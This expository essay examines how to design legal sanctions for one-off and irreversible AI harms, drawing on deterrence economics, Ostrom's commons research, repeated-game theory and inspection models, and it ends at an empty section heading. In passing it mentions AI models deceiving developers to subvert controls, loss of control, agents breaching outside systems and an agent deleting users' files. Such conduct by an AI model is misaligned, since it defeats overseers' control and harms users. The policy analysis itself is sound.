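# Designing Sanctions for One-Off and Irreversible AI Harms

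## What are sanctions for, and which AI harms are one-off or irreversible?

A sanction is a penalty or restriction that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule or causing harm. Examples include fines, damages, prison terms, public reprimands and the loss of a licence. Many regulators use graduated sanctions, which start mild and become more severe if violations recur or grow more serious. The best-known version is the enforcement pyramid, which the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence.

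Some failures by AI companies fit this scheme well. If a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sends a regulator a report two weeks late, a warning is a sensible first response. Little harm has followed, the company will owe more reports, and the regulator can fine it if the next one is late too. But if the same company releases a model that helps someone start a deadly epidemic, a warning would be inadequate even for a first offence, and a fine would come after the deaths. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) records the objection that, where the risk is potentially catastrophic, climbing the pyramid layer by layer may not be feasible, and the regulator may need to go straight to the upper levels. That helps only if the regulator acts before the harm occurs, because revoking a licence after an epidemic is also too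 late.

### What a sanction can do

Sanctions serve several purposes, and irreversibility affects some more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) lists three ways punishment might reduce crime: deterring, incapacitating or reforming potential offenders. The entry also treats condemnation as part of what makes something a punishment. A city can use a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, to discourage conduct without condemning anyone. Civil courts also use sanctions to compensate victims, and a record of past sanctions informs whoever deals with the offender next.

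Deterrence means dissuading someone by threatening a sanction. It can still work when the harm is irreversible, because the threat takes effect before the harm occurs, but it has to work the first time.

Incapacitation means barring someone from an activity in which they could do damage, as when a state revokes a driver's licence or closes a restaurant that serves spoiled food. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, pointed out that it works even on people who don't know of the threat or have no money for a fine. Its justification is the harm the party is likely to do in future. A past offence is good evidence of that, and requiring one makes abuse by the state less likely, but incapacitation can in principle be justified without one. It is therefore the purpose of sanctions best suited to irreversible harm, provided the authority acts before the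 harm occurs, since closing a laboratory after a dangerous release can prevent only later releases.

Irreversible harm undermines compensation more than the other purposes of sanctions. Damages can support a dead person's family but cannot bring that person back, and after a large enough disaster there may be no solvent defendant to pay them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build artificial general intelligence, considers the extreme case of an existential catastrophe, after which no legal system would survive to collect anything beyond the collateral the developer had posted in advance. Liability can still deter in that model because the developer does not know at deployment whether courts would survive a catastrophe.

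A sanction can reform an offender only if the offender will act again. Shavell gives information as one reason for treating repeat offenders more harshly, because people with a record may be more likely than average to offend again. If the event leaves the offender no chance to act again, that information about the offender is useless, although other companies may learn from it. A sanction can express disapproval in nearly any case, because a court can condemn conduct whose effects nobody can repair, but this does little for the victims.

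### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of when a threat works. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. In its simplest form the condition needs three quantities. Let *g* be the gain from the violation, *p* the probability that the violator ends up bearing a sanction, and *f* the size of that sanction in money. A violator who escapes keeps *g*, and one who does not escape keeps *g* − *f*. On average the violation is worth

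*p*(*g* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pf*.

The threat therefore deters someone who cares only about the average when *pf* ≥ *g*. The product *pf* is the expected penalty.

Suppose a developer would save $2 million by skipping a security review. The regulator catches one skipped review in five and fines the company $5 million. The expected penalty is $1 million, so skipping the review is still profitable. Doubling either the fine or the detection rate would raise the expected penalty to $2 million. Both changes deter equally, but more detection requires more inspectors, while a larger fine costs the public almost nothing. Becker showed that the cheapest way to deter offenders who are indifferent to risk is a very small chance of a very large penalty. This approach fails once the penalty exceeds what the offender can pay, making the offender what lawyers call judgment-proof.

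If offenders enjoy risk, raising the probability of punishment (*p*) by a given percentage deters them more than raising its severity (*f*) by the same percentage. Becker thought contemporary American crime data fit this pattern. We can only guess whether it holds for people who run AI companies, but if it does, regulators would deter more harm by improving detection than by raising fines.

The condition *pf* ≥ *g* does not depend on the size of the harm. Skipping the review is worth $2 million to the developer whether the flaw it would have caught leads to a day's outage or to a pandemic. Setting the penalty equal to the gain is therefore dangerous, because a small underestimate of the gain can permit a very large harm. Shavell gives the example of an act that earns the offender $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of damage. If a court underestimates the gain at $950 and sets the sanction there,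 the offender still makes $50 by going ahead. A sanction equal to the harm would deter the act even if the court made a large error. The condition is therefore best read as a minimum, and the worse the possible harm, the less sense it makes to set the penalty near that minimum.

### Repetition and reversibility

Discussions of AI disasters often conflate two separate properties of a harm, repetition and reversibility. A harm is one-off if there will be no further round in which whoever caused it could behave differently. It is irreversible if no one can restore the earlier state within a useful time, however much they spend. A harm can be one-off, irreversible, both or neither.

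| | Restoration possible | Restoration impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Further rounds** | A bank's model wrongly refuses loans, and the bank reverses the refusals and corrects the model | Chatbots contribute to a series of suicides; each death is final, but later rules can draw on earlier cases |
| **No further round** | A start-up's agent takes down a hospital's booking system for three days; backups restore it and the start-up closes | A developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or people permanently lose control of an AI system |

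Graduated sanctions suit the loan case. The bank can compensate the applicants, and the regulator can be patient with a first mistake because it will deal with the bank again.

Deaths are a harder case because each one can inform later rules, but those rules can't help the person who died. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, describe several lawsuits alleging that companies' chatbots contributed to suicides and self-harm among teenagers, and American states have begun to pass laws in response. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that acting in advance is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse, while responding afterwards lets society see what actually goes wrong and adjust. They expect a workable regime to need some of each. When deaths recur, a regulator has to decide how many it will accept in order to learn from them.

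The outage, by contrast, shows that a one-off event need not be especially hard for the law. There will be no next time with the start-up, so a threat to treat it more harshly then has no force. But ordinary damages would still achieve most of what anyone could want, provided the start-up can pay them.

The last combination is the difficult one. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to recall every copy. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The report also defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining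 control".

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but whether it causes irreversible harm depends on what the model can do and what people could already do without it. A developer that publishes a new model every few months is also a repeat player, so releasing a dangerous model is one-off only if the consequences leave no later round that matters.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Most real harms fall between the extremes in the table. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. Its description of risks that are "difficult or impossible to reverse" covers both permanent changes and persistent ones that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), even a widespread catastrophe may leave enough people, knowledge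 and infrastructure for humanity to avoid a permanent endpoint such as extinction.

A single event can also cause both kinds of harm. After the hospital outage, the bookings come back, but a patient who missed an urgent operation may not recover. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) formally models this by splitting an AI agent's harm into reversible and irreversible parts. The model has three defences: review catches harmful actions, reversal undoes their effects, and prevention removes the agent's ability to cause the harm. Its central result is that review and reversal cannot replace prevention against the irreversible part.

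If irreversibility comes in degrees, the law needs a line. Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposed one under the name Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. On this definition a harm is effectively irreversible if restoration "to functional equivalence" is not feasible within the time that matters for governance. The proposal then sends each harm down one of four tracks:

- repairable harms from a product stay with ordinary remedies;
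- irreversible but localised harms from a product fall under strict liability, which makes the responsible party pay without proof of carelessness;
- irreversible harms that spread through a whole system call for precautions in the design of the technology, such as traceable human oversight and records of where content came from;
- job losses, which follow from automation working as intended, go to economic policy.

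The definition is useful because it depends on whether things can work again, which is easier to judge than whether they are exactly as they were. Someone must still decide how long a recovery is too long. The tracks apply less well to catastrophes, since Duseja designed them around misinformation, defamation and lost jobs. A lasting loss of control would meet the definition immediately, but records of where content came from would do little to prevent it.

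### Who can face a sanction, and on what legal basis

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven groups: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers who build applications, supporting platforms and end users. A legislature can impose sanctions on any of them. It can also make a company's officers personally liable to fines, bans from office or prison, which matters most when the company cannot pay. States can sanction other states. People disagree about whether sanctioning an AI agent can be useful, but the question became practical in 2026, when agents breached outside computer systems. Bengio and colleagues also find it unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

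Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the court needs to know only how large the harm was. Under fault-based liability, the court must also weigh the likelihood of harm against the benefit of the act. A court may also award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter.

The remaining terms differ in timing. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguished between legal intervention before a dangerous act, after the act, and after the harm. A harm-based sanction applies only if harm occurs. An act-based sanction applies to the dangerous conduct itself, like a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers whether or not a fire breaks out. In principle the two can deter equally. If an act has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm, charging $100 for every such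 act gives the same incentive as charging $1,000 whenever the harm occurs. But to set the $100 charge, the authority must know the 10 percent probability, and for a kind of accident that has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate it. Garoupa and Obidzinski observe in *The Scope of Punishment* that criminal law usually relies on harm-based sanctions, while act-based ones are very common in regulation.

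AI law does not yet follow that pattern consistently, even in its rules on reporting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares the EU's AI Act with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and finds that under both, most duties to report an incident apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The clearest exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert controls, even if no damage has occurred. The paper proposes that authorities act before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

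## Why do graduated sanctions work when the parties keep dealing with each other?

Much of the case for starting with a mild penalty comes from communities that have shared a pasture, forest or irrigation canal for centuries. In *Governing the commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied such communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines and proposed eight design principles that the lasting ones shared. The fifth is graduated sanctions, under which users who break the rules are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials who answer to the users, impose these penalties.

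### Village forests and a Spanish canal

The Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka held mountain land in common, where their households cut timber, thatch and fodder. The villages opened the land only on set days, so anyone there at another time was plainly breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives", who rode through the commons in pairs every day. A detective dealt quietly with an occasional offender by demanding cash and sake for himself. The village confiscated the harvest, and the offender had to pay a further fine to get his horse and tools back.

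The penalty rose if the offence was more serious or the apology unconvincing. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, a chapter from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes the later steps. The head of the offender's household or a temple priest had to apologise for him and offer a larger fine. If he still showed no remorse, he was ostracised in stages: neighbours stopped socialising with him and then stopped trading with him, though they would still help at a funeral or a fire. He might also have to wear a red belt or odd socks as a reminder. Penalties took account of past behaviour, so a first offender might owe some sake and a fine, while someone who kept offending could face the last step, banishment from the village.

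The surviving books of fines from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district, record even milder penalties. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. The rules authorised high fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in that year's book only once, and about one in eight of the others appear more than five times. Ostrom estimates that the district's roughly 1,000 households had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, compared with about 200 recorded thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, farmers stole water on only about 3 percent of those chances.

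The guards, however, watched closely. They imposed more than one fine a day, and about a third of the farmers had an encounter with a guard each year. Becker's cheapest design was a very small chance of a very large penalty. Castellón used something close to the reverse, a large chance of a small penalty, and this kept the system going for centuries.

### Why a mild first penalty helps

People break rules for different reasons. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the date the headman had set. They needed the poles for their vegetables and believed that waiting until that date would be too late to save the crop. The village fined them but collected the fine as a donation to the school.

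A guard who catches someone for the first time has little way to tell whether that person is a careful user or a habitual cheat. Suppose that 90 of 100 users are careful and each has a 5% chance of breaking the rules in any season, that the other ten are cheats who each have a 50% chance, and that the guards catch every violation. In an average season they catch four or five careful users and five cheats, so a first offender is almost as likely to be careful as not. Among users caught two seasons in a row, only about one in twelve is careful. A small fine for the first violation costs the careful user little, and the village can save its heavy penalties for repeat offenders.

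Mild sanctions also keep the offender in the group. Ostrom borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to obey as long as they see others obeying, and those who don't obey face coercion. On this view, a fine matters partly because it assures everyone else that somebody is watching and that they aren't the only ones following the rules. A heavy fine on someone in real trouble would add little to that assurance and might turn that person against the group.

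A group without police or courts can demand only so much from an offender. As FAO explains, the offender will pay only if staying in the group, even after the fine, is worth more than leaving. Continuation value is the gains from future dealings that someone can lose by misbehaving now. The larger it is, the larger the penalty the group can collect.

The threat of expulsion is weak if the group would be worse off without the offender, because he can propose that everyone forget the matter and the others may well agree. The FAO chapter treats this as a limited problem for an overused commons, because the remaining users would probably be relieved to have one fewer. But a government that relies on a frontier developer for defence or public services may not be relieved to lose it.

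A small penalty is also easy to apply. A guard can collect some sake on the spot, without a trial, and a farmer will probably report a neighbour more readily if the neighbour faces a fine of a few pennies rather than ruin. The rules also gave people a reason to watch for violations. Japanese detectives kept the sake, Spanish guards kept part of the fines, and on many canals the next farmer in line was already there, waiting for the water.

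Regulators lack some of these advantages because they watch from outside. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, warned that weak outside enforcement can be worse than either strong enforcement or none. Strong enforcement makes people comply, and a group with no outside enforcement may develop its own norms. Weak outside monitoring can discourage those norms while leaving cheats a low risk of getting caught. An AI agency with mild penalties and few inspectors could have this effect.

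Villages also tolerated more rule-breaking when it did little damage. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village stole wood from the commons. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised, expected the thefts to be temporary and believed they could not really hurt the forest.

Ostrom also recognised the opposite case, in which a single violation can do so much harm to others, and offer the violator so much, that everyone has to comply every time. Her example is the village of Shiwa during a severe drought, when farmers were so tempted to break the dikes and take water illegally that the villagers could not trust even the guards. All the adult men patrolled the dikes every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. For the gravest violations, her evidence therefore points towards surveillance close enough to prevent them.

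### How well does the field evidence support the principle?

Ostrom chose her cases because they had lasted, so we cannot tell from them how often similar rules failed elsewhere. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed a wider set of 91 studies and coded 77 cases in which communities managed a shared resource, such as a forest, fishery, pasture or irrigation system. Of these cases, 36 had enough information to compare the presence of graduated sanctions with the outcome.

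| | Management succeeded | Management failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated sanctions present** | 13 | 7 |
| **Graduated sanctions absent** | 4 | 12 |

In this sample, 65 percent of the communities with graduated sanctions succeeded, compared with 25 percent of those without, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). Cox and colleagues call the principle "moderately well supported", with 2.3 cases in its favour for each one against. The principle that monitors should be users themselves, or answer to the users, had much stronger support, at 11.7 to one.

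These figures don't isolate the effect of graduation. Some communities in the bottom row may have used a flat fine and others no sanctions, so part of the gap could reflect the value of having any sanctions. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A study of 95 community forests in India, which Cox and colleagues discuss, found that forests were in worse condition where villages employed guards. It attributed this to villagers hiring guards and imposing fines more often when a forest is already in trouble.

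Graduated sanctions also have to be enforced to work. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties in their formal rules, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. Some critics doubt that close communities need sanctions at all. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, the researcher Frances Cleaver found that people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus, and the village that managed its water best also cooperated on many other things.

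*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to AI resources that a community holds in common, such as pooled data or computing power. Members could graduate their sanctions by cutting an offender's computing time before expelling it. Peers could take much less away from a company that owns its chips and models.

### The repeated-game condition

Game theory shows precisely how much future dealings have to matter. Its usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

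A player gets the temptation payoff *T* by defecting while the other cooperates. Each player gets the reward *R* when both cooperate and *P* when both defect. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, first measures these outcomes in years of jail, then adds a penalty that grows with each defection. Counting a year in jail as −1 gives *T* = 0, *R* = −1 and *P* = −2 before the penalty. If the players meet only once, a player who cares only about jail time defects.

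Now suppose they keep meeting, with no known last round. Each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the players are impatient or if the relationship may soon end. A player who always cooperates gets

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ).

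A player who defects gets the temptation payoff once and the mutual-defection payoff in every later round:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With the jail payoffs, the threshold is (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = ½. Defecting saves one year now and adds a year in every later round. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth −5 and defecting −8, so the threat deters defection. If δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth −1.25 and defecting −0.5, so the threat does not deter it.

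A larger temptation raises the threshold. If *T* were 8 instead of 0, δ would have to be at least 0.9. Cooperation can also fail if the players doubt that the relationship will last. Suppose a player weights next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's but thinks the relationship has only an even chance of lasting another year. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, just under the ½ that the original payoffs require.

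A punishment shorter than permanent retaliation can deter patient players. With the jail payoffs, suppose a defection leads to *n* rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. Defecting still saves one year, so the punishment deters if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.62, while a player with a factor of 0.55 would need three. The punishment can therefore be smaller and shorter when the future matters more to the offender.

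Limited punishment matters because people make mistakes. If someone slips once in fifty rounds, permanent retaliation will end cooperation after fifty rounds on average, while a two-round punishment suspends cooperation for two rounds each time. FAO adds that retaliation in kind makes little sense in a large group. If one farmer steals water and all the others respond by stealing too, they damage the whole system to punish one person. A fine avoids this because it falls on the offender alone. Ostrom noted that the all-or-nothing retaliation in these models did not match the behaviour in any case she had read or observed.

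### Harrington's inspection model

*Regulatory dealing* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes. The expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator has a limited inspection budget and cannot impose large fines, so it divides firms into two groups and uses the threat of moving them between groups as an additional sanction.

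Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give a version with numbers.

| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of inspection** | 20% | 50% |
| **Fine for a violation** | 50 | 300 |
| **Expected penalty** | 10 | 150 |
| **How a firm changes group** | An inspector catches it violating | An inspector finds it complying, and it then has a 90% chance of release |

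Suppose compliance costs 200 per period. That is more than the expected penalty in either group, so a firm that looked only at the current period would always violate. The result changes once the firm considers the future. Give each period nine-tenths the weight of the one before it, and take a firm in the closely watched group:

- If it always violates, it expects to pay 150 every period, a total cost of 1,500.
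- If it always complies, it pays 200 every period, a total of 2,000.
- If it complies until its release and violates again only in the lightly watched group, the total is about 877.

The last plan is the cheapest. Complying costs the firm 50 more this period than violating, but gives it a 45 percent chance of moving to a group where its future costs are about 277 lower. That chance is worth about 112 after discounting. Researchers who followed Harrington call this effect enforcement leverage.

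The chance of release gives firms a reason to comply. If a clean inspection led to release only 10 percent of the time, the third plan would cost about 1,737, and the firm would do better to violate forever. An earlier scheme by Joseph Greenberg added a third group for habitual offenders that no firm could leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually lands in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all every period.

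Harrington's scheme also allows many violations. The firm in the example violates whenever it is lightly watched, which in the long run is about 69 percent of the time. A regulator may tolerate that for late paperwork or slightly excessive smoke emissions, but could hardly do so where a single violation might start an epidemic.

When Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, the students responded to the incentives less sharply than the theory predicts. In the version worked through here, they complied 11 percent of the time in the lightly watched group and 63 percent in the other, compared with predictions of zero and 100 percent. Field data are more limited because nobody knows what uninspected firms do. A study of American pulp and paper mills found that regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after a violation, much as the model assumes. A study of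 Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

Firms might comply under weak penalties for another reason. *Regulatory dealing* models an agency that tolerates some violations in return for more compliance elsewhere. Both explanations require a continuing relationship, because a firm that expects no future dealings with the agency has no reason to comply in return for future leniency.

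A regulator can also sort firms by more than their past violations. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* (2015) proposes considering whether a firm has adopted cleaner technology. An AI regulator could similarly reward a developer for installing better safeguards before anything goes wrong.

### Heavier penalties for repeat offenders

Courts and regulators commonly punish a second offence more heavily than an identical first one. A record helps identify people who are likely to offend again, as Shavell noted. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* that it can also deter people who have not yet offended. Someone who knows that a conviction will bring heavier punishment for later offences has an extra reason to avoid the first one.

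Suppose a company can gain $82,000 from a violation this year and $120,000 from another next year. The regulator catches one violation in five and fines the company $400,000 each time, so the expected penalty is $80,000 and the company commits both violations. If the regulator raises the fine to $700,000 for a company with a record, the expected penalty for a repeat offence becomes $140,000, more than the company would gain from next year's violation. Getting caught this year would therefore cost the company next year's expected profit of $40,000. A one-in-five chance of losing $40,000 is an expected loss of $8,000, more than the $2,000 the company expects to make this year. The company therefore skips this year's violation and commits only next year's, although the fine for a first offence has not changed.

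In the example, the company still commits next year's violation because there is no later year in which its record could raise a penalty. Record-based penalties therefore deter least near the end of a relationship. They also help only where ordinary penalties are too low. If a fine already equals the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, raising it for repeat offenders could discourage conduct that does more good than harm.

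### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite applied similar reasoning to the way a regulator treats a single firm. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) had contrasted strict deterrence with a cooperative strategy based on flexible enforcement. Their enforcement pyramid combines the two. The regulator moves to a harsher sanction if the firm exploits its leniency, and becomes lenient again once the firm cooperates. Many firms will comply when asked, and punishing them at once would waste money and goodwill, but the others have to believe that the regulator will escalate.

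That belief depends on the middle layers. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency whose only real power is to revoke a licence is weak, because revocation is so drastic that it is rarely politically feasible. Firms know this and can ignore the agency's warnings. A regulator that can impose a moderate fine, then a larger one, then a short suspension has a believable next step at every point.

In *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002), Braithwaite presumes in favour of starting with dialogue, even when the risk is so grave that the first failure could be a disaster. He would apply this presumption to a company that has flouted its duty to run a nuclear plant safely and put thousands of lives at risk. Compelling reasons can override it, as when a gunman who has killed one hostage threatens to kill another.

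This makes some sense, because the operators of a plant usually know its faults better than any inspector and may stop admitting them if every admission leads to prosecution. But in the nuclear example, the plant has not yet failed, and the regulator can shut it down if the talks fail. Baldwin and Black's objection to escalating layer by layer is strongest where the regulator lacks that power or learns of the danger too late to use it.

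### Does reputation punish firms?

If customers, lenders and suppliers avoid companies that misbehave, a modest fine could come with a much larger private penalty. Economists have tried to measure that penalty from share prices. They take the fall in a company's market value when news of its misconduct breaks, subtract expected direct costs such as fines and lawsuits, and attribute the remainder to lost reputation.

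Companies caught misrepresenting their finances tend to lose much more from damage to their reputations than from legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that had faced enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for this misconduct. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out and another $3.08, of which about 36 cents reflected legal penalties and $2.71 reflected lost reputation.

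By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that when companies' environmental violations became public, the companies lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties. They concluded that legal penalties provide most of the discipline and reputation adds little.

The most likely explanation is that the victims differ. A company that lies in its accounts deceives the investors and lenders whose money it will need again, and they can protect themselves by charging more for that money. Suppliers and customers may also wonder what else the company has lied about. A factory that poisons a river harms people downstream who may never have bought its products. Its customers still get the same goods at the same price, so they have little reason of their own to stop buying.

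AI developers can harm both their customers and people who never deal with them. If an AI agent deletes its users' files, the users have good reason to switch to a competitor. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will never have been customers, and the model may still write good code for paying customers. Some customers would leave anyway, out of conscience or fear for their own safety, and some employees might too. But the environmental evidence gives little reason to count on their leaving.

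That evidence comes from publicly traded companies and mostly from violations far smaller than a catastrophe, so it cannot show how markets would react to thousands of deaths. But even if a company lost its reputation completely, its shareholders could not lose more than their shares are worth. A start-up with few assets and one chance to overtake its rivals may have very little reputation to lose.

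## What goes wrong when the first violation may be the last?

A Japanese village could fine a first offender just some sake and a little money because it could punish him again if he reoffended, and he would still have something to lose. An AI disaster can remove both conditions, and it causes several other problems for graduated sanctions.

### Escalation starts too low

Harré adds graduated sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma by giving each player a counter, *k*, of past defections. A player who defects serves an extra λ*k* years in jail, where λ sets how steeply the penalty rises. The first defection adds no extra years because *k* is still zero.

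Without the penalty, defecting saves a year of jail whatever the other player does. A player who looks only at the current round therefore keeps defecting until λ*k* is more than one year. Suppose λ = 0.4 and each defection has a 5 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, a danger that Harré's model leaves out.

| Defection | Extra penalty (years) | Net saving (years) | Chance of a disaster so far |
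|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| **Second** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9.8% |
| **Third** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14.3% |
| **Fourth** | 1.2 | −0.2 | The player no longer defects |

The penalty deters the player only at the fourth defection. By then the player has risked a disaster three times, and the chance that at least one has occurred is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

Steeper penalties can reduce the risk, but not below 5 percent. If λ is greater than 1, the player stops after one defection but still commits that one, because λ times zero is zero. To remove the remaining risk, the authority would have to add more than a year for the first defection, so the penalties would no longer start mild.

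Harré also suggests letting the counter fade, so that an occasional lapse doesn't count against a player forever. That is reasonable for an offence like stealing firewood, but here a player could defect again each time the counter had faded enough, and after fourteen defections a disaster is more likely than not.

Harré expects forward-looking players, especially AI systems that plan ahead, to hold back sooner because they foresee the heavier penalties. This can happen if the game continues. The other player's threat to defect forever after a first defection deters anyone with a discount factor of ½ or more, with or without the extra penalty.

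The counter alone is weaker because it penalises only further defections. A far-sighted player who expects the same payoffs in every round can still defect to save 1, 0.6 and 0.2 years, then cooperate for ever without further penalty. If the first defection ends the game, the player has no later penalties to foresee.

### The future stops mattering

Repeated dealings deter violations only if the violator has enough future gains to lose. If both players know which round will be the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then earns no future cooperation, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the ending is uncertain, but even a patient player may defect if the relationship has no better than an even chance of lasting another year, as may be true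 for a start-up that is running out of money.

A violation can also win a prize so large that future dealings no longer matter. Suppose a defection has probability *w* of putting the player beyond punishment, which in this game means never serving another year in jail. If it fails, the other player retaliates for ever. Defecting is then worth

−2δ(1 − *w*) / (1 − δ),

while cooperating is worth −1 / (1 − δ). Defecting therefore pays when

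*w* > 1 − 1/(2δ).

For a player with a discount factor of 0.8, the threshold is a 37.5 percent chance of winning. At 40 percent, defecting is worth −4.8 and cooperating −5, so a player that retaliation would otherwise have deterred defects. More patience helps only a little, because the threshold never rises above 50 percent. Since future payoffs are what it hopes to win, a player with a better-than-even chance of winning will defect however much it values them.

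Some leaders of AI companies describe artificial general intelligence as a prize of this kind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that key decision-makers appear to believe that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. This belief affects how they behave, whether or not it is right. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic claims in its stock-market prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A company that expects to lose without a particular breakthrough has less to gain from a long-term relationship with its regulator, though the claim isn't evidence that Anthropic plans to break any rules.

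Fear of losing future profits can also make a company more careful. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy costs the owners the firm's future profits as well as its current assets. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than is worthwhile for society. A firm that mainly fears running out of money takes too little care, because spending on safety makes running out more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this second group and worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Studies of other industries have linked low profit margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries, although tight budgets could also explain this.

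### Penalties stop at the offender's assets

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem, in which people take too little care because they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose an AI project has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth up to $10 billion to society. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They will therefore spend at most $1 billion to remove the risk, and will refuse a $2 billion precaution even though its benefit to society is five times its cost.

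Such a developer will still take some precautions. Suppose a $300 million security upgrade would halve the risk to 0.5 percent, and a further $2 billion programme would reduce it to 0.1 percent. The upgrade cuts the owners' expected loss by $500 million, so they pay for it. The programme would cut the expected harm to society by another $4 billion but the owners' expected loss by only $400 million, so they decline it.

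Courts can't correct this by awarding higher damages, because even a $10 trillion award would cost the owners only $100 billion. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, this developer's expected penalty from damages can never exceed $1 billion, so damages cannot deter a violation that earns it more than that.

Trout notes a small effect in the opposite direction, which the economist T. Randolph Beard identified. If the developer goes bankrupt, its victims can't collect money it has already spent on care, so care costs its owners slightly less than the full price. At a 1 percent risk, they save only about one cent per dollar spent on care. Trout also cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care.

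### Could AI companies survive a $20 billion judgment?

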